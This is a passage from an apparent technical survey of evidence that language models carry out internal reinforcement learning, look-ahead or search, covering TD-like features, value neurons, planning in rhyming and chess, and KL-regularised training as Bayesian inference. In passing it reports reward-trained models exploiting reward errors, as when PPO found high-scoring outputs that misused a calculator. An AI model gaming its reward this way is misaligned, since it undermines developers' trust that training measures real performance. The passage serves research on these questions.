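Kaneko and Baldwin's tests of score formats give some indirect evidence. Taken literally, the construction gives "82 points" a hundred times the weight of "0.82". With softmax attention at a temperature of 1, an output scoring 0.82 gets 1.2 times the weight of one scoring 0.61, but an output scoring 82 gets over a billion times the weight of one scoring 61. Yet the improvement after ten rounds was almost the same with decimals (0.19) and points (0.17). The models must be processing each score relative to its scale. A model inferring a scoring rule would naturally do this, but a network could also rescale the scores before taking a gradient step.

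In the replay experiment by Kwon and colleagues, showing the model the worst attempt made that attempt more likely, even when it was shown with its true low reward. This is evidence against an internal REINFORCE update with centred scores, which should make the attempt less likely. Simple copying predicts the result, but inferring the scoring rule doesn't obviously predict it.

### TD-like features in Llama 3

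There is more detailed internal evidence for something like temporal difference (TD) learning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict the next token. Earlier work had found TD updates in small transformers trained on reinforcement-learning tasks.

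In the main task, the model first chose left or right, which took it to an apple or an orange. It then chose left or right again and received points. The first choice earned no points itself, so its value depended on where it led. The researchers ran 100 games of 30 rounds and chose the actions at random in the first seven rounds of each. Llama 3 70B often learned the best path, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

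They compared the 70B model's choices with three simple models of behaviour. Q-learning uses TD errors to estimate the value of each action, including later rewards. A "myopic" version counts only immediate rewards, and the third model repeats frequent actions. Q-learning fit best, with a score of 2,729, compared with 2,864 for the myopic version and 5,745 for repetition (lower is better).

The difference between the first two is small. Averaged over the 4,600 to 6,000 choices in the experiment, Q-learning gave the actual choices a probability only 2% to 3% higher in relative terms. Q-learning was also not compared with a strong alternative. Each of the four paths earned a fixed number of points, so a player could remember that "left, then right" earned 9 and repeat it. Such a player would take later rewards into account without calculating a TD error.

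Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Llama's residual stream. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In layer 34 of 80, one feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of the Q-learning model. It jumped when Llama received an unexpected reward or reached an unexpected state. The second response distinguishes a TD error from a record of the last reward. However, the TD error leaves about two thirds of the feature's variation unexplained.

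Switching off this one feature made Llama play worse and less like a Q-learner. Switching off the layer's least TD-like feature did not make Llama less like a Q-learner. Fixing the TD-like feature at a strongly negative value made later layers track both action values and TD errors less closely.

These are interventions on a large language model, so they are stronger evidence than a probe. The control was weak, though, because a feature with almost no relation to the task might rarely be active, and switching it off would then change little. The experiment also doesn't show that the model makes an internal update. If the feature acts as a TD error, increasing it after a particular action should raise the estimated value of that action and leave the values of unrelated actions unchanged. The interventions showed that the feature matters for good play, but they didn't test this prediction.

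In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of a separate Q-learning agent on a 5 × 5 grid. Random rewards made Llama's predictions worse. Switching off four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agent's TD error also made them worse, while switching off control features had little effect. Reversing the sign of every reward did less damage than removing the rewards. This is odd if Llama learns values from the rewards, because reversed rewards should mislead it. Llama may have used the unusual reward mainly as a marker of the goal.

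In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama predicted the next word in a sequence produced by a random walk on a network of 15 points in three clusters. TD learning can also estimate how often each point will come up in future, a quantity called the successor representation. Features in Llama matched this quantity better than a table of transition probabilities, with maximum correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 respectively. The best possible prediction accuracy was 25%, and switching off the most TD-like feature reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

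This result suggests that pretraining might produce TD-like features because looking several steps ahead can help predict text, even without rewards. The result also makes these features weaker evidence of policy optimisation, because a network can use TD errors to improve its predictions without changing its behaviour to earn more reward.

### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value estimates inside models as they solved problems. The reward is whether the model's final answer is correct, and the prompt contains no scores. "Value neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream that help a probe predict whether the model will succeed. "Dopamine neurons", named after brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards, help predict how much each paragraph of the solution changes the chance of success.

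Before a model started its answer, the value probe ranked a solvable problem above an unsolvable one about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of problems. Ranking by question length alone was right 62% of the time, so the probe may in part be a rough measure of difficulty.

In a version of Qwen-2.5-7B, setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero reduced accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random neurons changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Accuracy on factual questions changed little when Xu and colleagues zeroed the value neurons in one of these layers. But a maths solution is much longer than a factual answer, so small errors have more chance to accumulate. Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with coordinates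 that have unusually large activations.

The model in these interventions, Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, had already gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as had the 14-billion-parameter version in many of the other tests. Most of the remaining models were instruction-trained. To test whether reward training had created the value neurons, the researchers compared the original Qwen-2.5-7B with two reward-trained versions. Roughly 45% of the top 1% of value neurons in the original were also in the top 1% of each trained version, compared with about 1% by chance. So some information about likely success was probably present before the reward training, though the interventions don't show that the original model used it.

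A model could estimate value perfectly without updating its policy, just as a student can know that a solution is going badly without knowing how to fix it. Xu and colleagues used their dopamine probe to improve answers by generating four possible next steps and keeping the one with the highest prediction. This raised accuracy on maths problems, but a program outside the network compared the predictions and chose the step.

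### "Internal policies"

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, write that a language model "secretly contains internal policies". They obtain these by converting the residual stream after an intermediate layer into token probabilities, as the network normally does only after the final layer. If h⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector after layer l and U is the matrix that produces the token scores, the internal policy is

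$$\pi^{(l)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(h^{(l)}U^{\top}\big)$$

Every transformer has these distributions by definition, including one with random weights. Each one is what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In the Qwen and Llama models that Tan and colleagues examined, the distributions were spread over many tokens in early layers and concentrated on a few by the end. Qwen3 models narrowed their predictions gradually, while Llama models did so mostly in the last three layers. Tan and colleagues describe this as exploration followed by convergence, but no layer tries an action or receives a reward during the forward pass.

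The optimisation in the paper's title is ordinary training. An outside algorithm first adjusts the weights so that an intermediate layer's distribution favours successful answers, and then trains the whole model in the usual way. For Qwen3-4B, the first stage targets layer 6 of 36. Continuing that stage for too long made the full model worse at predicting text.

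## Do language models choose words for their later consequences?

An agent can improve its choices without any record of past rewards by working out where each option would lead. A chess player does this by imagining the reply to each of several moves and playing the move with the best outcome. Computer scientists call this search. It is a stronger sense of policy optimisation than learning from scored attempts, because the choice depends on outcomes that haven't happened yet. A network that searched within a forward pass would clearly be a mesa-optimiser.

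A language model would be searching if it represented several ways the text could continue, rated them, and picked the next token because of what would follow it. Much of what looks like search doesn't require all of these steps.

### Looking ahead in order to predict

Suppose a prompt ends with "Someone who handles financial records is", and the sentence can continue with "an accountant" (probability 0.6), "an auditor" (0.1) or "a bookkeeper" (0.3). The correct probability of "an" is then 0.7, so a good predictor has to take into account the nouns that could follow. But it weights each noun only by how probable it is, not by how good an outcome it would be.

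Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning by two causal conditions. The model must internally represent a later word, and that representation must cause the model to write the word (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to write a suitable lead-in, such as "an" before "accountant" (backward planning).

Decoding a later word from the activations doesn't meet either condition. A probe could predict the future output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though counting needs no plan. A model might also represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

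Even the two conditions together fall short of search. A model can meet both with a single planned word and no alternatives.

### Why training might favour preparation

People plan what they write, so their earlier words contain clues about later ones. A poet who needs a rhyme for "grab it" may settle on "rabbit" and build the line around it. A model that guesses "rabbit" early can better predict the words leading up to it.

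The training algorithm also rewards preparation directly. Later positions read earlier ones through attention, so an error at position 10 can change how the network computes its vectors at position 3. If $L_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position $i$, the total gradient is

$$\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial\theta_i}$$

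The terms with $j>i$ reward features at position $i$ that help with later predictions, even if they are useless for the next one.

Pretraining gives a model an incentive to prepare for later tokens, but not to choose the present token for its consequences, because the text is fixed. If the model predicts "a" where the text has "an accountant", the next position still receives "an", so the mistake doesn't affect what follows. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the incentive to plan, and that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may strengthen it.

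### Deliberate preparation or a by-product

Some features help later predictions only because they were already useful for predicting the next token. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls these features breadcrumbs, and calls computing features specifically to help later predictions pre-caching. To separate the two, the paper uses "myopic" training, which removes the terms with $j>i$. Each position is then trained only to predict its own next token, though later positions can still read what it computed.

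They first tried a task that strongly favours preparation. Each position receives a random number x, and some positions must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to compute each sine when its number arrives. Two-layer transformers trained in the ordinary way learned to do this. When 30% of positions required the sum, their normalised loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 after myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

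On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. But these experiments started from normally trained models, so part of the gap may reflect how hard it is to undo earlier training.

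A third reason a feature can appear where it has no immediate use is that a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps in one place will also appear in others. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) measured this in a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. They estimated how much each part of the gradient had pushed the network towards its final representation of the board. For squares that didn't affect the next legal move, the 95% interval was 2.93 to 9.91 for shared weights and 0.55 to 3.05 for preparation for later use. So even a feature with no immediate use is weak evidence that training built it for later.

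Some circuits do need preparation. Rofin and colleagues found that myopic networks couldn't learn a task that required something like an induction head.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Some of the most detailed evidence of look-ahead comes from a chess network rather than a language model. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate search program, but the researchers used the network alone, with one forward pass per move. The network is a 109-million-parameter transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token.

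The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from a slightly altered board into the original. Doing this in layer 10 at the square where the player's *second* move would land lowered the log odds of the correct *first* move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential other square had an average effect of 0.55.

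A probe predicted the second move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. One attention head often carries information from that square back to the landing square of the first move. Setting the head's single attention weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

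This is good causal evidence that the network uses a future move to choose the present one, at least on hard puzzles. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several sequences of moves. However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concludes that learned priors can override look-ahead.

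Leela's training may have favoured look-ahead. Leela learned from the output of an earlier version that used the search program, much as a language model learns from people who planned their sentences. But the search program examines future moves far more systematically than most writers consider future words.

### Rabbits and habits

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

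To trace the computation, the researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts, made of 30 million features that often have recognisable meanings. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and find a rhyme only at the end.

When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model, it tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to suit. They could also make it write "green", which doesn't rhyme, by suppressing both candidates and adding a "green" feature. The intervention worked only when applied at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

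The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. This is evidence of both forward and backward planning. Two candidate words were active at once, but that isn't evidence of search. Features for the rhyming sound activated both words, and the model may have just used the more strongly activated one. The experiments don't show that it evaluated how good each finished line would be.

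Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that many studies of planning cover only one or a few prompts, because testing every feature would take millions of interventions.

### Does planning grow with scale?

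Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On sentences like the one about financial records, the two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Its features for "accountant" activated other features that promoted "an", and switching off such planning features made "an" less likely. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had similar features, and amplifying them fivefold corrected many of these models' mistakes.

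Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyming sound from earlier text as it neared the end of the line. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. The words before the new rhyme also changed, but they didn't make it any easier to reach than the original words did. This suggests forward planning without much backward planning.

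Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the plan?*, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion about 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They deleted the last word of each couplet's second line and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first. All the models restored the original rhyming sound more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have made that sound more likely.

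The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt and the new rhyme features switched on, so a slightly better lead-in might have made little difference. Maar and colleagues' test can succeed with a short lead-in, such as "bathed in golden" before "light". Hanna and Ameisen also found some features that set up short phrases like "in the night". Both studies' results fit planning a few words ahead better than planning a whole line.

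Maar and colleagues could also change the rhyme in every model by altering activations at the last word of the first line. But this is much like changing that word in the prompt, so it doesn't show that the model had stored a plan. The line break is a better place to look for a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions by replacing the activations at one position, in all layers, with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line then took the new rhyme.

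| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

A probe could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in all three of the largest models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. The other two are further examples of models that contain information they hardly use. Size alone doesn't produce this mechanism, since the 70-billion-parameter model lacked it. Maar and colleagues found a similar effect at the line break in the much smaller Gemma 2 9B.

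In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads that read from the last word accounted for about 90% of the effect that Ma and Rui could get by changing a single layer. The line break may therefore hold a copy of the rhyming sound rather than a particular word like "rabbit". The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which might plan further ahead.

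### Are the options compared by a value?

There is some evidence that networks represent several options at once. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes small transformers trained to find paths. When two routes were correct, before answering, the transformers encoded the one they didn't take more strongly than an unrelated decoy, by a factor of 7.6 on the short version of the task and 1.45 on the long one. However, a network can encode a second correct route without rating it.

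In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (October 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues came closer to finding the values. They studied models that write long solutions to maths problems. They stopped each solution at a point where the next token was uncertain, and took every token with a probability of at least 1% as a candidate. They generated 128 continuations from each candidate and defined its value as the share that reached the correct answer. For Qwen3-1.7B, the values of the best and worst candidates differed by an average of 7.3 percentage points.

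Some of that difference must be noise, because a success rate near 50% measured from 128 continuations has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. But linear probes could predict which candidates had higher values on problems they hadn't seen, and did so better than the model's own token probabilities, even though noise in the measured values makes this harder.

The probes read the activations after a candidate token was added to the text. Each candidate therefore needed its own forward pass, and a program outside the model compared the scores. Using those scores to choose tokens improved the model's accuracy, which suggests that the model wasn't making full use of the information in its activations.

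None of these studies shows a network comparing options by their value within a forward pass. The "value neurons" that Xu and colleagues found aren't evidence of this either, because they help predict whether a solution will succeed, not which next step would be best. To show such a comparison, researchers would have to find values for several candidates before the model commits to one, change those values, and check that the model then picks the candidate with the highest value.

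## Can posterior sampling and policy optimisation be the same computation?

A network can produce words with good consequences without comparing options as it writes, because the comparison may have happened during training. When developers train a language model on rewards, they often add a penalty for drifting from the original model. The best policy under that objective is a Bayesian posterior, so in this case policy optimisation and posterior sampling have the same target distribution.

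### Deriving the identity

Let π₀(y) be the probability that a reference model, usually the model before reward training, gives to a complete output y. Let r(y) be the reward for that output. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence of π from π₀, and β sets how much reward each unit of divergence costs. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

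$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, but its values don't add up to one. Dividing by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution, π*:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z doesn't depend on π, so the best policy is the one with no divergence from π*, which is π* itself.

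Suppose the reference model gives two outputs probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54, so the second output's probability rises to 0.40 after normalisation. This policy has an average reward of 0.40 and a divergence penalty of 0.11, whereas always giving the second output would have a reward of 1 but a penalty of 1.61. With β = 0.5, the second output's probability is 0.65, and it approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

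### Reading it as Bayes' rule

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. This likelihood can exceed one, but subtracting a large enough constant from every reward prevents that without changing π*. For example, with β = 1 and rewards of −1 and 0, the likelihoods are 0.37 and 1.

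A judge could accept each output with these probabilities. The second output would then make up 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.37), or 0.40, of the accepted outputs. Anyone could therefore sample from π* without training, by generating outputs from the reference model and discarding those the judge rejects. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) similarly uses the identity to simulate reinforcement learning by sampling from agents whose weights are inaccessible.

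This posterior is over complete outputs, not over latent tasks such as a coin's bias or the slot machine payout rate in Thompson sampling. Its likelihood comes from a reward and a β that the developer chose, rather than from an observation about the world.

### What training puts into the forward pass

Amortised inference trains a network in advance to give answers that would otherwise need a fresh calculation each time. Reward training with a KL penalty amortises sampling from π* by adjusting the weights until ordinary generation produces roughly the outputs that the judge would have accepted.

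The model still writes one token at a time, so each forward pass has to supply suitable next-token probabilities. If s is the text so far and a is a possible next token, the ideal probabilities satisfy

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid s)\times\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\exp(r(y)/\beta)\,\big|\,s,a\big]$$

The last factor is an average over all the ways the reference model might continue. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to begin with A or B. Outputs that begin with A always earn a reward of 0.5, while those that begin with B earn either 0 or 1, with equal probability under the reference model. The average rewards are equal, but with β = 0.25 the factor is 7.4 for A and 27.8 for B. The ideal policy therefore begins with B 79% of the time, because it can then favour the better ending, which it reaches in 98% of those cases.

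The identity concerns only output probabilities, so a network could produce that 79% without predicting a reward or representing either ending as it runs. The identity also gives no reason to think that a model trained only on text does anything similar, because pretraining has no reward or reference model, and therefore no π* to approach.

The reward, like the prior, must be chosen independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain, because any model π that produces only outputs its predecessor π₀ could have produced is the exact optimum for the reward β log(π/π₀). A model fine-tuned on cookery books, for example, is the posterior for a reward that favours recipes.

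### The best output or a random good one

Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output or outputs. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward. They cite studies of translation, summarisation and code generation in which reward-trained models lost fluency and variety.

Collapse is sometimes desirable, though. Someone who asks for 17 × 24 wants 408 every time. With β = 0.5, the policy in the first example still gives the worse output 35% of the time. If users want variety, a developer could reward it directly instead of relying on the variety in web text. On this view, the penalty is mainly a practical way to keep the model exploring and stop it from exploiting errors in the reward. The posterior is a more natural goal when the feedback is unreliable, or when the developer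 wants a model that predicts text well.

Korbak and colleagues accept that people may want only the single best translation or summary. But they argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's most probable output is often poor.

They also argue that this kind of training works because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. They say that reward training degenerates without the penalty, while other distribution-matching methods succeed without reinforcement learning. More recent results weaken this argument, at least for problems with checkable answers. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on maths problems without the penalty (β = 0). Training was stable and accuracy improved. They also cite several other recent projects that dropped the penalty.

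Short training can have much the same effect as a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the reference. A run of 500 steps, as in some of Mittal and colleagues' experiments, may therefore keep the model near the reference even without a penalty, but the objective then does not direct it to π*.

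### Fine-tuning a model to sample

In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained language models explicitly to sample from the posterior. They used generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a method that trains a model to produce each output with probability proportional to a score. In a simple test, they asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The distribution of its answers had a KL divergence of 3.37 from a uniform one, and GFlowNet training reduced this to about 0.0001.

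PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, taught the model to give valid numbers but left their distribution heavily skewed. The identity predicts this, because equal rewards preserve the reference model's proportions.

Hu and colleagues then treated the written reasoning between a question and its answer as the unknown. For a question X and answer Y, the posterior probability of the reasoning Z is

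$$p(Z\mid X,Y)=\frac{p(XZY)}{\sum_{Z'}p(XZ'Y)}$$

A language model can easily calculate the numerator for any given line of reasoning Z, but it can't add up the numerators for every possible Z to get the denominator. The researchers used the numerator as the score and trained GPT-J to write reasoning for sums, with a calculator that handled two numbers at a time. The training sums had three or four numbers. The table shows accuracy on new sums.

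| Training method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO found outputs that scored highly but didn't use the calculator correctly. The score came from the model's own probabilities, which were a poor measure of good reasoning, and a method that pursues the highest score suffers most from such errors. Hu and colleagues point out that the GFlowNet objective is equivalent to one that reinforcement-learning researchers already used, so the comparison is between matching a distribution and seeking its peak, rather than between Bayesian inference and reinforcement learning. GFlowNet training's advantage also depended on the task and the amount of data. For classifying film reviews as subjective or objective, it beat supervised fine-tuning with 10 labelled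 examples (71.4% against 64.3%) but not with 50 (87.7% against 89.7%).

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, September 2026) extended the identity to other kinds of training. One is reward-weighted fine-tuning, which samples outputs from the reference model and trains a model to imitate each with weight exp(r/β). With β = 1, 100 samples from the first example would contain about 80 of the first output, each with weight 1, and 20 of the second, each with weight 2.72. The second output would then have 54/134 of the total weight, or 0.40, as before. Fan also proposes using such weights when training a model to learn from prompts, so that a forward pass would approximate the reward-based posterior for a new context.

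Methods with the same target can still change a model's weights in different ways. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3-4B, reward-weighted fine-tuning changed the weights in a quite different direction from GRPO, a method related to PPO that compares several answers to the same problem (a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.20). PPO and GRPO changed the weights in almost identical directions (a similarity of 1.000) when the samples stayed close to the reference model. This is weak support for the Bayesian account, because both are policy-gradient methods and used the same rewards.

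Part of the reason may be that the methods measure distance from the posterior differently. KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖π*), which mainly penalises giving probability to outputs that are unlikely under the posterior. Reward-weighted fine-tuning minimises KL(π*‖π), which mainly penalises giving little probability to outputs that are likely under it. Both are minimised by π* if the network can represent it exactly. A more limited network can only approximate π*, and the best approximation depends on which divergence is minimised.

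### Sharpening a model without a reward

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether sampling alone could match reward training. They tried to sample complete outputs from the power distribution, which is proportional to π₀(y)^α and makes likely outputs even more likely when α is above 1.

Lowering the decoder's temperature sharpens each token's probabilities separately, so it isn't equivalent to sampling from the power distribution. Suppose one output begins with A and has probability 0.4, and three begin with B and have probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, a sample from the power distribution begins with A 57% of the time, since 0.4² is larger than 3 × 0.2². At the corresponding temperature of 0.5, a sample begins with A only 31% of the time, since 0.4² is smaller than 0.6². Sampling from the power distribution therefore requires information about what follows each token.

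Karan and Du approximated it by repeatedly rewriting the text from a random position onwards and using the relative probabilities of the old and new versions to decide which to keep. This generated about nine times as many tokens as normal. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with α = 4, on competition maths, programming and graduate-level science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
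|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Sampling at low temperature, which needs no extra computation, also gives most of the improvement. Later methods make power sampling more efficient. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports cutting latency by more than a factor of ten, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting where the model is uncertain about the next token.

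*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) connects power sampling to the identity. If the reward is the reference model's log-probability, then exp(r/β) is π₀(y)^{1/β}, and the optimum is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. Tomihari and Sato also amortised the sampling by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own power samples for 500 problems. On MATH500, its accuracy with ordinary sampling rose from 50.8% to 64.3%. At low temperature, the fine-tuned model reached 72.2%, slightly above the original model's 71.4% with power sampling.

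Their formula for when sharpening helps is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[r^*]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\big(r^*,\log\pi_0\big)$$

where r* is the true reward, such as correctness, and π_α is the power distribution. Sharpening improves answers only if the likelier ones tend to be better. In the first example the better output is the less likely one, and α = 2 lowers its probability from 0.20 to 0.06. Sharpening can also do harm when several answers feed into one decision, as *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns. If all three outputs beginning with B gave the right answer, most ordinary samples would be right, but most power samples would be wrong.

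The early samplers probably did not reach the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, examined one that develops 64 outputs in parallel and found only six distinct beginnings in the final set. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the sampler scored 76.9% on MATH500, while generating 16 low-temperature answers and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability scored 77.0%.

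Talwar and colleagues then trained models directly towards the power distribution. The instruction-trained Qwen model improved to 78.4%, but the base version collapsed into very short outputs. Each extra token multiplies an output's probability by at most one, so the power distribution tends to favour short outputs. Karan and Du's samples were longer than ordinary ones, averaging 679 tokens compared with 600, which fits the suspicion that their sampler had not reached the power distribution.

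Mittal and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to maximise its original log-probabilities. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 63.5% at its best checkpoint to 19.6% by the end of training. When they left the end-of-text token out of the reward, final accuracy was 60.0%, so the preference for short outputs explains most of the drop. Training on correctness instead gave 66.9%.

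On harder competition problems, power sampling from Qwen3-4B-Instruct did worse than ordinary sampling, while training on correctness helped. The covariance formula would predict this if the model's most likely solutions to hard problems are usually wrong.
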